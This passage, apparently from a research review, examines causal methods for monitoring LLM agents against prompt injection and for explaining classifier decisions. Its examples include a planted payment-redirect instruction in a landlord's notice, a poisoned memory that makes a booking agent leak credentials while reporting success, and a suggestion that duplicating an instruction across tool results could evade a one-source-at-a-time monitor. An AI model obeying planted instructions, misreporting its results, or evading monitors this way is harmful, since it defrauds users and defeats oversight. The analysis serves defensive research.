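The monitor measures influence, but security depends on whether the user authorised the action. A tool result strongly influences both the payment to Alice and the payment to Mallory, so both have the same arrow from outside content to the action. The assumed graph omits the variable that distinguishes them, which is the set of actions the user has permitted. A user who asks the agent to pay Alice permits a payment to her account, whatever its number is. Another source can supply that number, but doing so gives it no authority to choose the recipient.

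Influence and authority are easy to confuse because benchmarks usually change them together. In a typical attack, the outside text, the action and its authorisation all differ from the harmless case. A monitor can therefore score well by detecting strong outside influence, a spurious feature, without checking whether the action was authorised.

CausalArmor's code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues based their evidence against it on a score they rebuilt from the published formula. Their version let 3.4% of attacks succeed with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a calibration test, while Kim and colleagues report less than 1% for the same model. The rebuilt monitor may therefore differ from the original in some details. Such differences affect the central finding less, because the published formula itself gives credit to whichever source supplies a value that is hard to guess.

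A false flag in CausalArmor may also do little harm, because it leads to cleaning rather than a block. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt monitor activated its defence for 18. Each cleaning took about 2.4 seconds on average, and the check did not establish that any task failed as a result. The cleaning step corrects for some of the causal score's errors, because the language model that does the cleaning receives the user's request and can leave legitimate values in place. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user tells the agent to follow a landlord's notice, which announces a rent increase and also contains a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. The monitor removes the planted instruction, and the agent then updates the rent.

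### What happened when the monitor could block actions

AttriGuard does block actions, so a wrong verdict has more direct consequences. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones, all based on the same 24 cases.

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the rerun matched | 29.2% | 57.5% |
| Reached the language-model judge | 70.4% | 42.1% |
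| Blocked, as a share of those the judge reviewed | 66.3% | 85.1% |
| Blocked overall | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. The rerun contained the same unauthorised action more than half the time, which AttriGuard treats as proof that outside content did not drive the call. Ahad and colleagues do not establish why these matches were so common.

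These results do not show that AttriGuard generally blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones. The 240 runs of each kind are repetitions of only 24 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in block rates includes zero, ranging from 36 points lower for unauthorised actions to 15 points higher. The researchers also chose the actions in advance, so the figures do not measure how often real attacks succeed.

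AttriGuard performed better when agents carried out 14 benchmark tasks from start to finish, with five runs per task under each condition. When outside content contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. Both remaining failures appear to have come from a software fault that left some calls unchecked, which a patch corrected. The outcome the user had authorised occurred in 54.3% of runs without the monitor and 67.1% with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

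In the same runs, the agent went on to achieve the authorised outcome in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the nine where it mistakenly blocked an authorised one. When the outside content contained no added instruction, the authorised outcome occurred in 58.6% of runs without the monitor and 50.0% with it.

### Checking permission separately

Ahad and colleagues recommend that monitors treat influence as evidence and check authority separately. For the payment to Alice, such a check would compare the recipient with the request, regardless of which source supplied the account number. It would still need a trustworthy way to confirm that the number belongs to Alice. *AttriGuard* also acknowledges that causal attribution cannot verify whether delegated content is authentic.

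Reading the content for its meaning only partly solves the problem. AgentWatcher, another monitor in the comparison, uses a language model to apply written rules to the text that most influenced an action. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but also reduced the task completion rate from 60% to 28%.

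A stricter design prevents outside content from influencing the plan at all, instead of testing whether it does. In the AttriGuard experiments, one such system, CaMeL, stopped every fixed attack, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% for the undefended agent. The protection is strong if the user's request determines every step, but the design obstructs tasks in which the agent must read something before deciding what to do.

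### Written reasoning as a mediator

CausalArmor also provides evidence about the second assumption. When the monitor cleaned a planted instruction but left the agent's later reasoning visible, 1.75% of attacks succeeded on average. Hiding that reasoning reduced the figure to 0.29%. In one example, the agent had already written that it needed to pay to unlock a file, and this plan led it to pay even after the monitor had cleaned the file.

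Outside content can therefore influence an agent's action through its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on reading that reasoning requires the stronger assumption that little of the relevant influence reaches the action by any other route.

Some methods for improving language models' answers make this assumption explicit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, assume the graph

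prompt → written reasoning → answer
prompt ← bias from training → answer

and apply front-door adjustment. The model first writes many lines of reasoning for the same question. The method groups similar ones and uses the size of each group to estimate P(reasoning | prompt). For a representative of each group, it then selects worked examples, puts them before the question and asks the model several times for an improved answer. The share of these attempts that give a certain answer serves as an estimate of P(answer | do(reasoning)). Finally, the method multiplies the two estimates, adds up the products for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

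Front-door adjustment requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the reasoning, and that no hidden cause affect both the reasoning and either the prompt or the answer. Zhang and colleagues say they ignore confounding of the reasoning to simplify the graph. They justify this by noting that models often reason correctly until the last step, but they also write that biases from training can make the reasoning itself incoherent. In that case, the bias affects both the reasoning and the answer.

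The direction of another arrow is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues say their hidden variable may stand for implicit reasoning that the model does not write down. But the prompt causes this reasoning, so the arrow should run from the prompt to the hidden variable. This makes the hidden variable a second mediator instead of a confounder, and the prompt can then affect the answer without going through the written text.

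Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, acknowledge that the front-door conditions may not hold for every task. Their method uses short sketches of reasoning as the mediator and sorts questions by type. If a question comes with external knowledge, such as a supporting passage, the method also adjusts for that knowledge, which is one possible confounder because it may affect both the question and the reasoning. With or without this adjustment, the method assumes that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

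Li and colleagues also treat the question as a constant and say that one can drop the average over other questions. For questions without external knowledge, the formula then becomes

Σr P(r | q) P(a | r, q) = P(a | q)

where q is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. The right-hand side is the ordinary probability of the answer, so the adjustment has disappeared. The method does vary the worked examples, so its calculation is not exactly this one. But the causal formula does not explain what the variation achieves.

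Both papers report that their methods give more accurate answers than other prompting methods. That makes the methods useful, but it is weak evidence that the causal graph is correct, because combining many attempts and choosing relevant examples could improve accuracy whatever the causal structure is.

### Which structures language models actually have

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They replaced the reasoning steps with random ones while keeping the instruction, and measured how far accuracy fell. They then kept the original steps and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the instruction. If a change significantly lowered accuracy, they drew a causal arrow from the part they had changed to the answer.

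The study covered five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, which write out a long thinking process before the steps. Each model did six tasks in mathematics or logic, giving 30 model-task combinations per group. For the reasoning models, an effect of either the thinking process or the steps counted as an effect of reasoning.

| Structure | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the hint? | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
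|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | No | No | 27% | 3% |

Only the chain is compatible with the front-door condition that the prompt's whole effect on the answer pass through the reasoning. In the common-cause and full-connection structures, the instruction also affects the answer directly. In the isolation structure, Fu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls an answer from memory, so the question would bypass the reasoning. The condition is therefore in doubt for 70% of the combinations with ordinary models and 37% of those with reasoning models.

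GPT-4's results on nine-digit addition show how badly front-door adjustment could fail. The model's accuracy was 99.8% with its own reasoning steps and 99.4% with random ones, so the steps hardly affected it. A misleading hint reduced accuracy to 82.6%, a drop of about 17 percentage points. Front-door adjustment would estimate this effect as close to zero, because it counts only the effect that passes through the steps.

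The chain label does not mean that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. GPT-4 received this label on a logic task even though random reasoning steps lowered its accuracy only from 70.8% to 62.6%. The drop was statistically significant, but many of the correct answers evidently did not depend on the steps. The tests also covered only one kind of direct influence, a suggested answer, so a model that resists such hints might still respond directly to another part of its prompt.

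### How training changes the structure

Fu and colleagues compared versions of the same models at different stages of training. Each effect in the table below is the average fall in accuracy as a share of the largest possible fall.

| Model version | Tasks with a chain | Effect of the reasoning | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model | 3 of 6 | 39.9% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0 of 6 | 32.4% | 39.4% |
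| Mistral 7B, after training on human preferences | 1 of 6 | 30.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 1 of 6 | 61.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after further reinforcement learning | 4 of 6 | 58.7% | 5.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, weakened the role of the reasoning. Training on human preferences made Mistral less sensitive to hints, but its reasoning also had less effect than in the base model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check had the best result. It raised the number of chains, but mainly by weakening the direct path, since the average effect of the reasoning fell slightly.

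Two larger models trained partly or mostly by this kind of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had chains in five of six tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had chains in three, the same number as an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base. The imitation-trained model was more accurate than the instruction-tuned one, so better answers did not imply a better causal structure.

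The study's percentages may not apply to the much stronger models released since. Its tasks also had answers that a program could check, the kind of task this reinforcement learning rewards. An agent's decision to send an email or make a payment may depend on its written reasoning more or less than those answers did.

A developer can measure a prompt's overall effect on a fixed model's answers without front-door adjustment, by choosing two prompts, running the model many times with each and comparing the answers. The model's biases may shape the answers, but they do not confound the comparison because they do not affect which prompt the developer chose. The comparison measures the prompt's whole effect, including any part that bypasses the written reasoning, but it does not show how large that part is.

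## Confident but wrong explanations from a wrong graph

A causal graph can also affect the explanations a system gives for its decisions. A moderator who asks why the system blocked a message may be told that it was blocked because of a certain phrase and would have passed without it. If the graph is wrong, this explanation may be false, and the moderator will not be able to tell from its wording or its margin of error.

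### From arrows to "because"

Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, describe a method that turns a graph into sentences. One example concerns a man called Hans, who is less mobile than average. The graph is

age → nutrition, age → health, nutrition → health, health → mobility

and each arrow has a sign. Better health raises mobility and Hans's health is below average, so his health becomes a "because". The method then explains his health in the same way. High age lowers health, so it is another "because". Good nutrition should have improved his health, so it becomes an "although". The strengths of the arrows determine which cause gets the word "mostly". In the finished explanation, Hans's mobility is poor because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, although his nutrition is good.

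The data show only which values are above or below average, and the words that connect them come from the graph. If the last arrow ran from mobility to health, the same rules would produce the explanation that Hans's health is poor because his mobility is poor. The rules cannot express doubt about an arrow. In another example, the researchers recorded 500 runs of a computer game and used statistical methods to learn graphs from them. They simply assumed that these graphs were causal, and the method explained a character's moves just as plainly.

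Explanations of the form "without X it would have passed" need equations as well as a graph. Suppose a system assumes that harm = 0.30 × slang + everything else, and counts a message as harmful if its harm is above 1. One message has a slang score of 1 and a harm of 1.4. The system calculates a counterfactual in three steps:

1. It works out "everything else" for this message, which is 1.4 − 0.30 = 1.1.
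2. It sets slang to zero and keeps everything else the same.
3. It recalculates the harm, which is now 1.1.

The system calculates that the message would still have been harmful without the slang, so it reports that slang was not the reason. But if the true effect of slang is 0.60, everything else adds up to only 0.8, and the message would have been harmless without it.

### An interval that ignores the graph

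Adding a confidence interval to the 0.30 does not help if the graph is wrong. In the front-door example where the developer left out a direct effect of 0.3, the estimate is 0.30 on average, while the true effect is 0.60. The table shows the interval for an estimate of 0.30.

| Messages in the sample | 95% confidence interval | Gap between the interval and the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
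| 1,000 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.297 to 0.303 | 0.297 |

As in the two-forum example, the interval covers only sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The error of 0.30 from the missing arrow stays the same. With 1,000 messages, sampling accounts for only 0.3% of the expected squared error. An interval centred on 0.30 would include the true value only if the sample had about a dozen messages or fewer.

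When the graph is wrong, more data of the same kind makes the explanation look more trustworthy without making it more accurate. To allow for a wrong graph, the margin of error must cover several possible graphs, as it does in some methods.

### Why the classifier flagged it and why it is harmful

"Flagged because of the phrase" may be a claim about the classifier or about the world. A developer can test the claim about the classifier by deleting the phrase, running the classifier again and comparing the scores. This requires no assumptions about what causes harm, because the developer can run the classifier on any text. The claim about the world is that the phrase harms readers, and unless someone runs an experiment with readers, any conclusion about it depends on the assumed graph.

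The two answers can easily differ. If a classifier has learned to associate a forum's slang with harm, deleting the slang will lower the harm score even if the slang hurts nobody. A phrase may also hurt people without affecting the score.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) make the same distinction using the example of a person who trusts someone because they are a Capricorn. This person may indeed not trust a Sagittarius, but that is not evidence about whether star signs affect trustworthiness.

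Building a graph into the classifier makes it easier to confuse how the classifier uses a word with how the word affects readers. A developer who has adjusted for the forum may read the remaining word weights as the words' effects on readers. Deleting a word from the input still shows only how the classifier uses it. This test can confirm that the classifier behaves as the graph requires, but not that the graph is right.

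### Advice that passes its own check and fails

Some explanations depend on both the classifier and the world. One is recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision, such as a loan approval. The adviser can run the classifier on any set of features, but must use a causal model to predict how changing one feature will affect the others. In a simulation, researchers know the true causal model, so they can count how often the advice works.

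Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven features, including income, savings and loan size, in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). The advice to applicants always used the correct graph, but the equations had to be estimated from data. The table shows how often the advice would have changed the decision.

| How the adviser estimated the equations | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
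|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Flexible curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many possible curves, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The failures in this experiment therefore came from wrong equations, not a wrong graph. They were probably so common with the linear classifier because the smallest change needed takes an applicant only just past the threshold, where a small error can reverse the result. The safety margin solved this, but it made the required changes about a sixth larger with the linear classifier.

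Karimi and colleagues also prove that no amount or type of data can generally guarantee that recourse will work, unless the change has no effect on other features, because even a perfect experiment does not show what would have happened to one individual. Suppose an experiment finds that half of all messages hurt someone, with or without a certain phrase. The phrase may make no difference to any message, or it may make every harmless message harmful and every harmful one harmless. Both would produce the same results, but for a harmful message that contains the phrase, the explanation "without the phrase, it would have been harmless" is false in the first case and true in the second.

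*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies recourse when the graph is also uncertain. In its opening example, the data cannot show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action for the applicant differs between the two graphs, and each action fails if the other graph is true.

In one of their experiments, an adviser picked a candidate graph at random, estimated its equations by linear regression and looked for the easiest change that would work. Each setting had 1,000 rejected cases.

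| Setting | Possible graphs | Cases with advice | Advice that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, all linked | 6 | 963 | 282 (29%) |
| Chain of 20 variables | 20 | 438 | 177 (40%) |
| Loan, applicant can change savings directly | 4 | 973 | 973 (100%) |
| Loan, applicant cannot change savings directly | 4 | 522 | 392 (75%) |

Every piece of advice had passed a check against the graph that produced it, but in the three-variable setting the advice worked less than a third of the time. Using flexible equations raised that success rate to 59%, and also requiring the advice to work under all six graphs raised it to 99%.

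The loan results show that a wrong graph can also be harmless. In all four loan graphs, savings affect none of the other features, so raising them requires no prediction about those features. This is the exception in Karimi and colleagues' proof. An explanation is therefore safer if it concerns a feature that the classifier uses directly and that affects no other feature.

Advice that works under most of the graphs can also fail under the true one. In the 20-variable chains, Li and colleagues also used flexible equations and accepted advice if it worked under at least 16 of the 20 graphs. All 436 pieces of advice passed a second check on new samples from the estimated models, but only 184 (42%) worked under the true model. The true graph was always among the 20, but it could be one of the four under which the advice was allowed to fail. The success rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage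 points across ten versions of the chain, so the advice nearly always worked in some versions and almost never in others. A developer with only one system cannot tell which of these groups it resembles.

Misplaced confidence in one graph made the advice worse. In a separate test with 500 cases, weighting all graphs equally produced 205 pieces of advice, of which 162 worked. Putting 80% of the weight on one wrong graph produced 258, of which 38 worked. The researchers deliberately chose an overoptimistic graph, so this result shows possible rather than typical damage.

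These experiments are in some ways easier than real cases, because the true graph was always among the candidates and there were no hidden common causes. They also involve no real applicants. Still, they are the most direct evidence that a causal explanation can pass every check a system makes against its own models and still be false.

A wrong graph can also produce a wrong explanation of why a decision is fair. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had, for example, the person's sex been different. A lender that considers education may pass this test if the graph has no arrow from sex to education, and fail if it has one. Li and colleagues cite *Counterfactual fairness with graph uncertainty* (Valério and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the search for a graph on resampled data, fits linear equations to each resulting graph and assesses fairness under all of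 them.

### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Even a claim about the classifier alone can be wrong if the developer tests one change at a time. Suppose a message contains two slurs, and the classifier flags any message that contains at least one. Deleting only one slur leaves the flag in place, so neither appears to matter. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a classic example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it.

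Mueller discusses researchers who switch off parts of a neural network one at a time and draw a causal graph from the results. If two parts do the same job, which is called overdetermination, switching off either one changes little, so the experiment itself can produce a misspecified graph that omits both. Sometimes one part suppresses a backup, which takes over when the first part fails. Researchers have found such backups in language models, and can detect them by leaving the first part switched off while they test the others. With overdetermination, they have no such clue about which parts to switch off together, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

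Mueller also recommends activating a part where it is normally inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears. In the example with the slurs, adding each one to a harmless message would reveal both causes. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several parts push towards the same output, their effects often add up, and each part then has a measurable effect.

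An attacker could easily create overdetermination in text, for example by planting the same instruction in two tool results. A monitor that removes one source at a time, such as CausalArmor, might then attribute little of the action to either result.

A chain of causes can also mislead when every link is correct. In another of Mueller's examples, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they duck. But it would be odd to conclude that the hiker survived because of the boulder. The boulder both threatens the hiker's life and prompts the action that saves it, and these two effects cancel. A method like Dhami and Kersting's, which explains each cause by its own causes, can therefore suggest a false conclusion about the whole chain.

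### Finding what made an agent fail

Developers can investigate an AI agent's failure by changing part of what the agent saw and rerunning it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) applies this method to agents that store memories from earlier tasks and retrieve some of them before each action. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks routine but directs the payment to an attacker's address, so the agent leaks the user's credentials while reporting a successful booking. Only neutralising this memory prevents the leak, although another, harmless memory looks suspicious.

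To find the cause of a failure, the method restores the agent's state just before an action and reruns the agent from there, once with all the original memories and then once per memory with only that memory neutralised. A language model neutralises a memory by removing suspected harmful instructions and keeping ordinary facts. The tools, settings and random seed stay the same. The method repeats these comparisons and takes a majority vote on four questions: whether the action changed, whether the attack disappeared, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether the agent now completed the task.

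This is better evidence than an explanation from an assumed graph, because the developer has changed the suspected cause. But it relies on the neutralised memory differing from the original only in its harmful content, so the researchers discard comparisons that don't meet this condition. The method also changes only one memory at a time. If two memories contain the attacker's address, neutralising one may change nothing, and the method could identify neither as a cause. If an attack needs three harmless-looking fragments, neutralising any one of them would stop it, and the method would identify all three as causes.

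Replaying a run for every memory is too slow while an agent is working, so Pan and colleagues train a second model to predict the replay results from information available before the action. The live warning is a predicted causal effect, and the second model, like any other classifier, could rely on spurious features. A developer who wants to know why an agent failed should run the replay rather than rely on the warning alone.

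Pan and colleagues also describe related methods. Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow change individual steps of an agent's run to find the cause of a failure. Causal Analyst learns a causal graph over features of prompts to identify which features directly lead a model to break its safety rules. Its explanations depend on that graph, while a replay does not.

### Does an explanation need a causal model?

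In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) considers six questions about the data, the model and its decisions, such as why a decision would have been different for another input. The paper proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six, and that any other gives at least one wrong answer.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because it follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. The paper defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi replies that the theorems define an ideal to aim for, and accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases.

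Wachter and colleagues argue, by contrast, that explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future without a causal model. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. They say a causal model would be hard to build and hard to explain to the public.

This is convincing for understanding and contesting a decision. An applicant who really earns £45,000 can point out the mistake, and correcting one wrong entry does not change the others. Wachter and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicted law students' performance. For some students, the smallest change that would have given an average score included changing their race to white. This shows that the classifier used race, and finding it out required no theory of what makes a good law student.

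The argument is weaker when the aim is to change future decisions. Wachter and colleagues also generated explanations for a diabetes classifier, such as the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would be about 0.5. This correctly describes the classifier, but a patient might take it as medical advice. Changing her insulin level could alter her other measurements, and a lower score would not necessarily mean a lower risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accept that an accurate causal model may help a doctor choose a treatment.

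Karimi claims that even imperfect causal models give more reliable explanations when the stakes are high. The recourse experiments give reason to doubt this, since advice based on one randomly chosen graph failed 71% of the time in the three-variable setting. But the experiments did not include advice that ignores causes, so they do not show that such advice would work better. Treating every feature as independent is also a causal assumption, and it is often false.

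When a site blocks a message, it therefore doesn't need a causal graph to tell the writer which words changed the classifier's score, provided it has tested combinations of words as well as single words. It can tell the writer that those words would have hurt readers only if it has evidence of their effect on readers.

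## Testing the graph and hedging against its errors

A developer can catch some errors in a causal graph by testing it before building it into a system. For the rest, the developer can calculate how large an error would have to be to change a conclusion, or use methods that allow for several graphs. The more possible errors these methods allow for, the less the developer can generally conclude.

### Testing the independences a graph implies

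The graph forum → slang → harm has no arrow from forum to harm, so it implies that forum and harm are independent among messages with the same amount of slang. A developer can test this. In a linear model, the correlation between forum and harm must equal the correlation between forum and slang times the correlation between slang and harm. If both of these are 0.5, the graph predicts 0.25, and a correlation of 0.1 in a large sample would show that the graph is wrong.

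The test does not reveal which part of the graph is wrong. At least two corrected graphs fit these three correlations exactly:

| Correction | Effect of slang on harm | Other influence |
|---|---|---|
| The forum also affects harm directly | 0.6 | The forum's direct effect is −0.2 |
| Slang and harm share a hidden cause | 0.2 | The hidden cause adds 0.3 to their correlation |

The hidden cause explains the failed test because it and the forum both affect slang, which makes slang a collider, so holding slang fixed creates an association between the forum and harm. Whether to adjust for the forum depends on which of the two corrections is right. If the forum affects harm directly, adjusting for it gives the right answer, 0.6. If there is a hidden cause, the forum is an instrument, and adjusting for it increases the error from 0.3 to 0.4.

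Passing a test is weak evidence for a graph, because small samples miss weak links. A developer needs about 3,100 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 that remains after accounting for slang. Two errors in the graph can also cancel out, so a wrong graph can pass. Padh and colleagues add that independence tests become difficult when many variables must be held fixed, and that mistakes compound in algorithms that run one test after another. The output of the PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, can even depend on the order in which the variables are listed.

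The most important assumptions often have no testable consequences. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instruments in which the data cannot confirm that the arrows each method rules out are absent. The data can still contradict the assumptions behind an instrument. Suppose phones suggest a phrase to some writers at random. With the suggestion, 70% of messages contain the phrase and hurt someone. Without it, 40% contain the phrase and hurt nobody. If the suggestion were a valid instrument, at least 70% of all messages would hurt someone if they contained the phrase, and at least 40% would hurt nobody. These two groups cannot overlap, but their shares add up to more than 100%, so the suggestion must be related to harm in some way other than through the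 phrase. If the shares had added up to less, the instrument could still have been invalid.

### Changing the input

Developers of AI systems can often run an experiment where other researchers have only observational data. In the two-forum example, the same 2,000 messages fit both a graph in which the forum is a confounder and one in which it is a mediator. If the doubt is about whether the site's sorting software responds to the phrase, a developer can submit test messages to the software, once with the phrase and once without, and no reader has to see them. If the copies with the phrase go to forum B more often, the phrase affects which forum a message goes to.

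*UNMASK*, from August 2026, uses edited inputs to check whether a text classifier relies on a suspected spurious feature. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The developer keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
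3. The developer looks at texts where the pattern is present but that label is wrong, and keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the label unusually often.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label.
5. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits clearly lower the probability it gives to the associated label.

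| Task | Classifier | Patterns tested | Patterns the classifier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Same task | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxicity of online comments | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Sentiment, two data sets | BERT | 5 and 8 | 0 and 0 |

RoBERTa is a language model similar to BERT but trained more extensively. The two used different patterns even though they learned from the same sentence pairs, so a correlation in the data does not show that a particular classifier relies on it. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, but neither classifier used it.

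The paper treats the two zeros for sentiment as correct, because words of praise correlate with a positive label for a good reason. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because an edit that preserves the sentiment must express it in other words, and the classifier may still rely on sentiment words in general.

The procedure cannot show whether a pattern is spurious. One of the ten toxicity patterns was derogatory language, which many people would consider a legitimate sign of toxicity. Calling it spurious means leaving out the arrow between derogatory language and toxicity in the graph, and editing the classifier's input does not test whether that arrow belongs there. The language model also proposed patterns for preference data used to evaluate reward models. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the preference. The researchers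 did not test a reward model, so this finding is only about the data.

The edits have limits too. In a check of 100, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can also change properties of the text other than the pattern, and a program cannot detect some kinds of shortcut, such as a topic or a writing style. When a text contains several patterns, the procedure usually removes them together. This avoids the problem of the two slurs, where deleting either one changes nothing, but the separate effect of each pattern is then unknown.

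Finding the patterns was still useful. The researchers used them to balance the toxicity data and retrained only BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and mentioned group rose from 59% to 72%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When no experiment is possible, a sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. The bias from an omitted confounder is the product of the strengths of its links to the supposed cause and to the outcome, so the developer can calculate how strong those links would have to be to account for the whole estimate.

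The robustness value, which Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced in 2020, expresses the answer as one number. Suppose a hidden confounder explains a share v of the variation in the treatment that the measured variables leave unexplained, and the same share of the remaining variation in the outcome. The size of the bias is then at most

v / √(1 − v) × (SD of remaining outcome / SD of remaining treatment)

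where SD is the standard deviation. The robustness value is the v at which this equals the estimate. If f is the estimate multiplied by the SD of the remaining treatment and divided by the SD of the remaining outcome, then

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose slang and harm both have variance 1 and the estimated effect is 0.30, with no other measured variables. The robustness value is 27%, so a confounder that explains less than 27% of the variation in both slang and harm could not account for the whole estimate.

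If the estimate is 0.05, the robustness value is only 5%, so a fairly weak confounder could produce it. With 100,000 messages, the estimate would still be highly statistically significant, at about 16 standard errors from zero.

### Three estimates of one effect

A developer who distrusts back-door adjustment might switch to another method, such as instruments or proximal inference, both of which Huang and McCartan compare with back-door adjustment. Proximal inference uses two measured stand-ins for the hidden confounder. One may be related to the treatment but must not affect the outcome, and the other may be related to the outcome but must not affect the treatment.

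Their example comes from a study by Hager and Krakowski of secret police surveillance in the Polish region of Upper Silesia under Communism. Hager and Krakowski examined whether more surveillance of a municipality changed the amount of individual protest there, measured by refusals to work on Saturdays. The instrument is the number of local priests who secretly cooperated with the police. The Catholic Church assigned priests to parishes, so this number may have been unrelated to local dissent. Proximal inference uses the same number as one stand-in and past Russian occupation of the area as the other.

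The estimates below show how many standard deviations protest changes for each standard deviation increase in surveillance. The last column shows how badly each method's assumptions would fail if a hidden variable were as strong as the strongest measured one.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Robustness value | Violation with a comparable hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | −0.30 | 0.05 | 33% | 4.5% |
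| Instrument | −0.81 | 0.11 | 1.7% | 10% |
| Proximal inference | −0.63 | 0.07 | 1.1% | 10% |

All three estimates are statistically significant, and sampling error can hardly explain the gap between the first and the other two. In the linear model that Huang and McCartan use, all three methods estimate the same effect, so at least one method's assumptions must be wrong.

The alternatives have far lower robustness values, even though their larger estimates should take more bias to explain away. The formula for an instrument's bias shows why. With all variables at variance 1 and no other measured variables, it is

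(d + b × q) / c

where c is the correlation between instrument and treatment, d is the instrument's direct effect on the outcome, b is the hidden confounder's effect on the outcome, and q is the correlation between the confounder and the instrument. Take d = 0, q = 0.1 and c = 0.3. The bias is 0.03 if b is 0.1, but 0.17 if b is 0.5. Unmeasured confounding of the outcome therefore amplifies a flaw in the instrument. People usually turn to instruments because they suspect strong confounding, which is when such a flaw does the most damage. Proximal inference has a similar problem, since the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplies errors in the choice of the second stand-in.

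The gap between the estimates also shows how strong hidden confounding would have to be. If the instrument is valid, the true effect is −0.81, and hidden confounding has shifted the back-door estimate by 0.51. To cause that shift, a confounder's correlation with surveillance, after accounting for the measured variables, would have to be at least about 15 times that of population, the strongest measured variable. This minimum assumes that the confounder explains all the remaining variation in protest. For proximal inference, the factor is 11.

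The back-door estimate may still not be the best. Huang and McCartan warn that robustness values do not show which method has the least bias, and that comparisons with measured variables cannot rule out a stronger hidden variable. They also suggest that the police may have watched places with unusually strong opposition more closely. Such opposition would also increase protest, so the true effect could well be stronger than −0.30. The back-door estimate is the closest of the three if the true effect is weaker than about −0.46, and the instrument is closest if the true effect is stronger than about −0.72.

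### Bounds over many graphs

A developer can list the arrows that are certainly present and certainly absent, and leave the rest open, instead of choosing one graph. In the two-forum example, a developer who knows that the phrase and the forum are linked, but not which affects the other, would report that the phrase's effect lies between 0 and 0.36.

With more variables there are too many graphs to try each one. Padh and colleagues search among them instead:

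1. The program gives each uncertain arrow an adjustable number, which determines how likely the arrow is to appear.
2. It draws a graph using these numbers, finds a set of variables that is valid to adjust for in that graph, and estimates the effect with a single regression.
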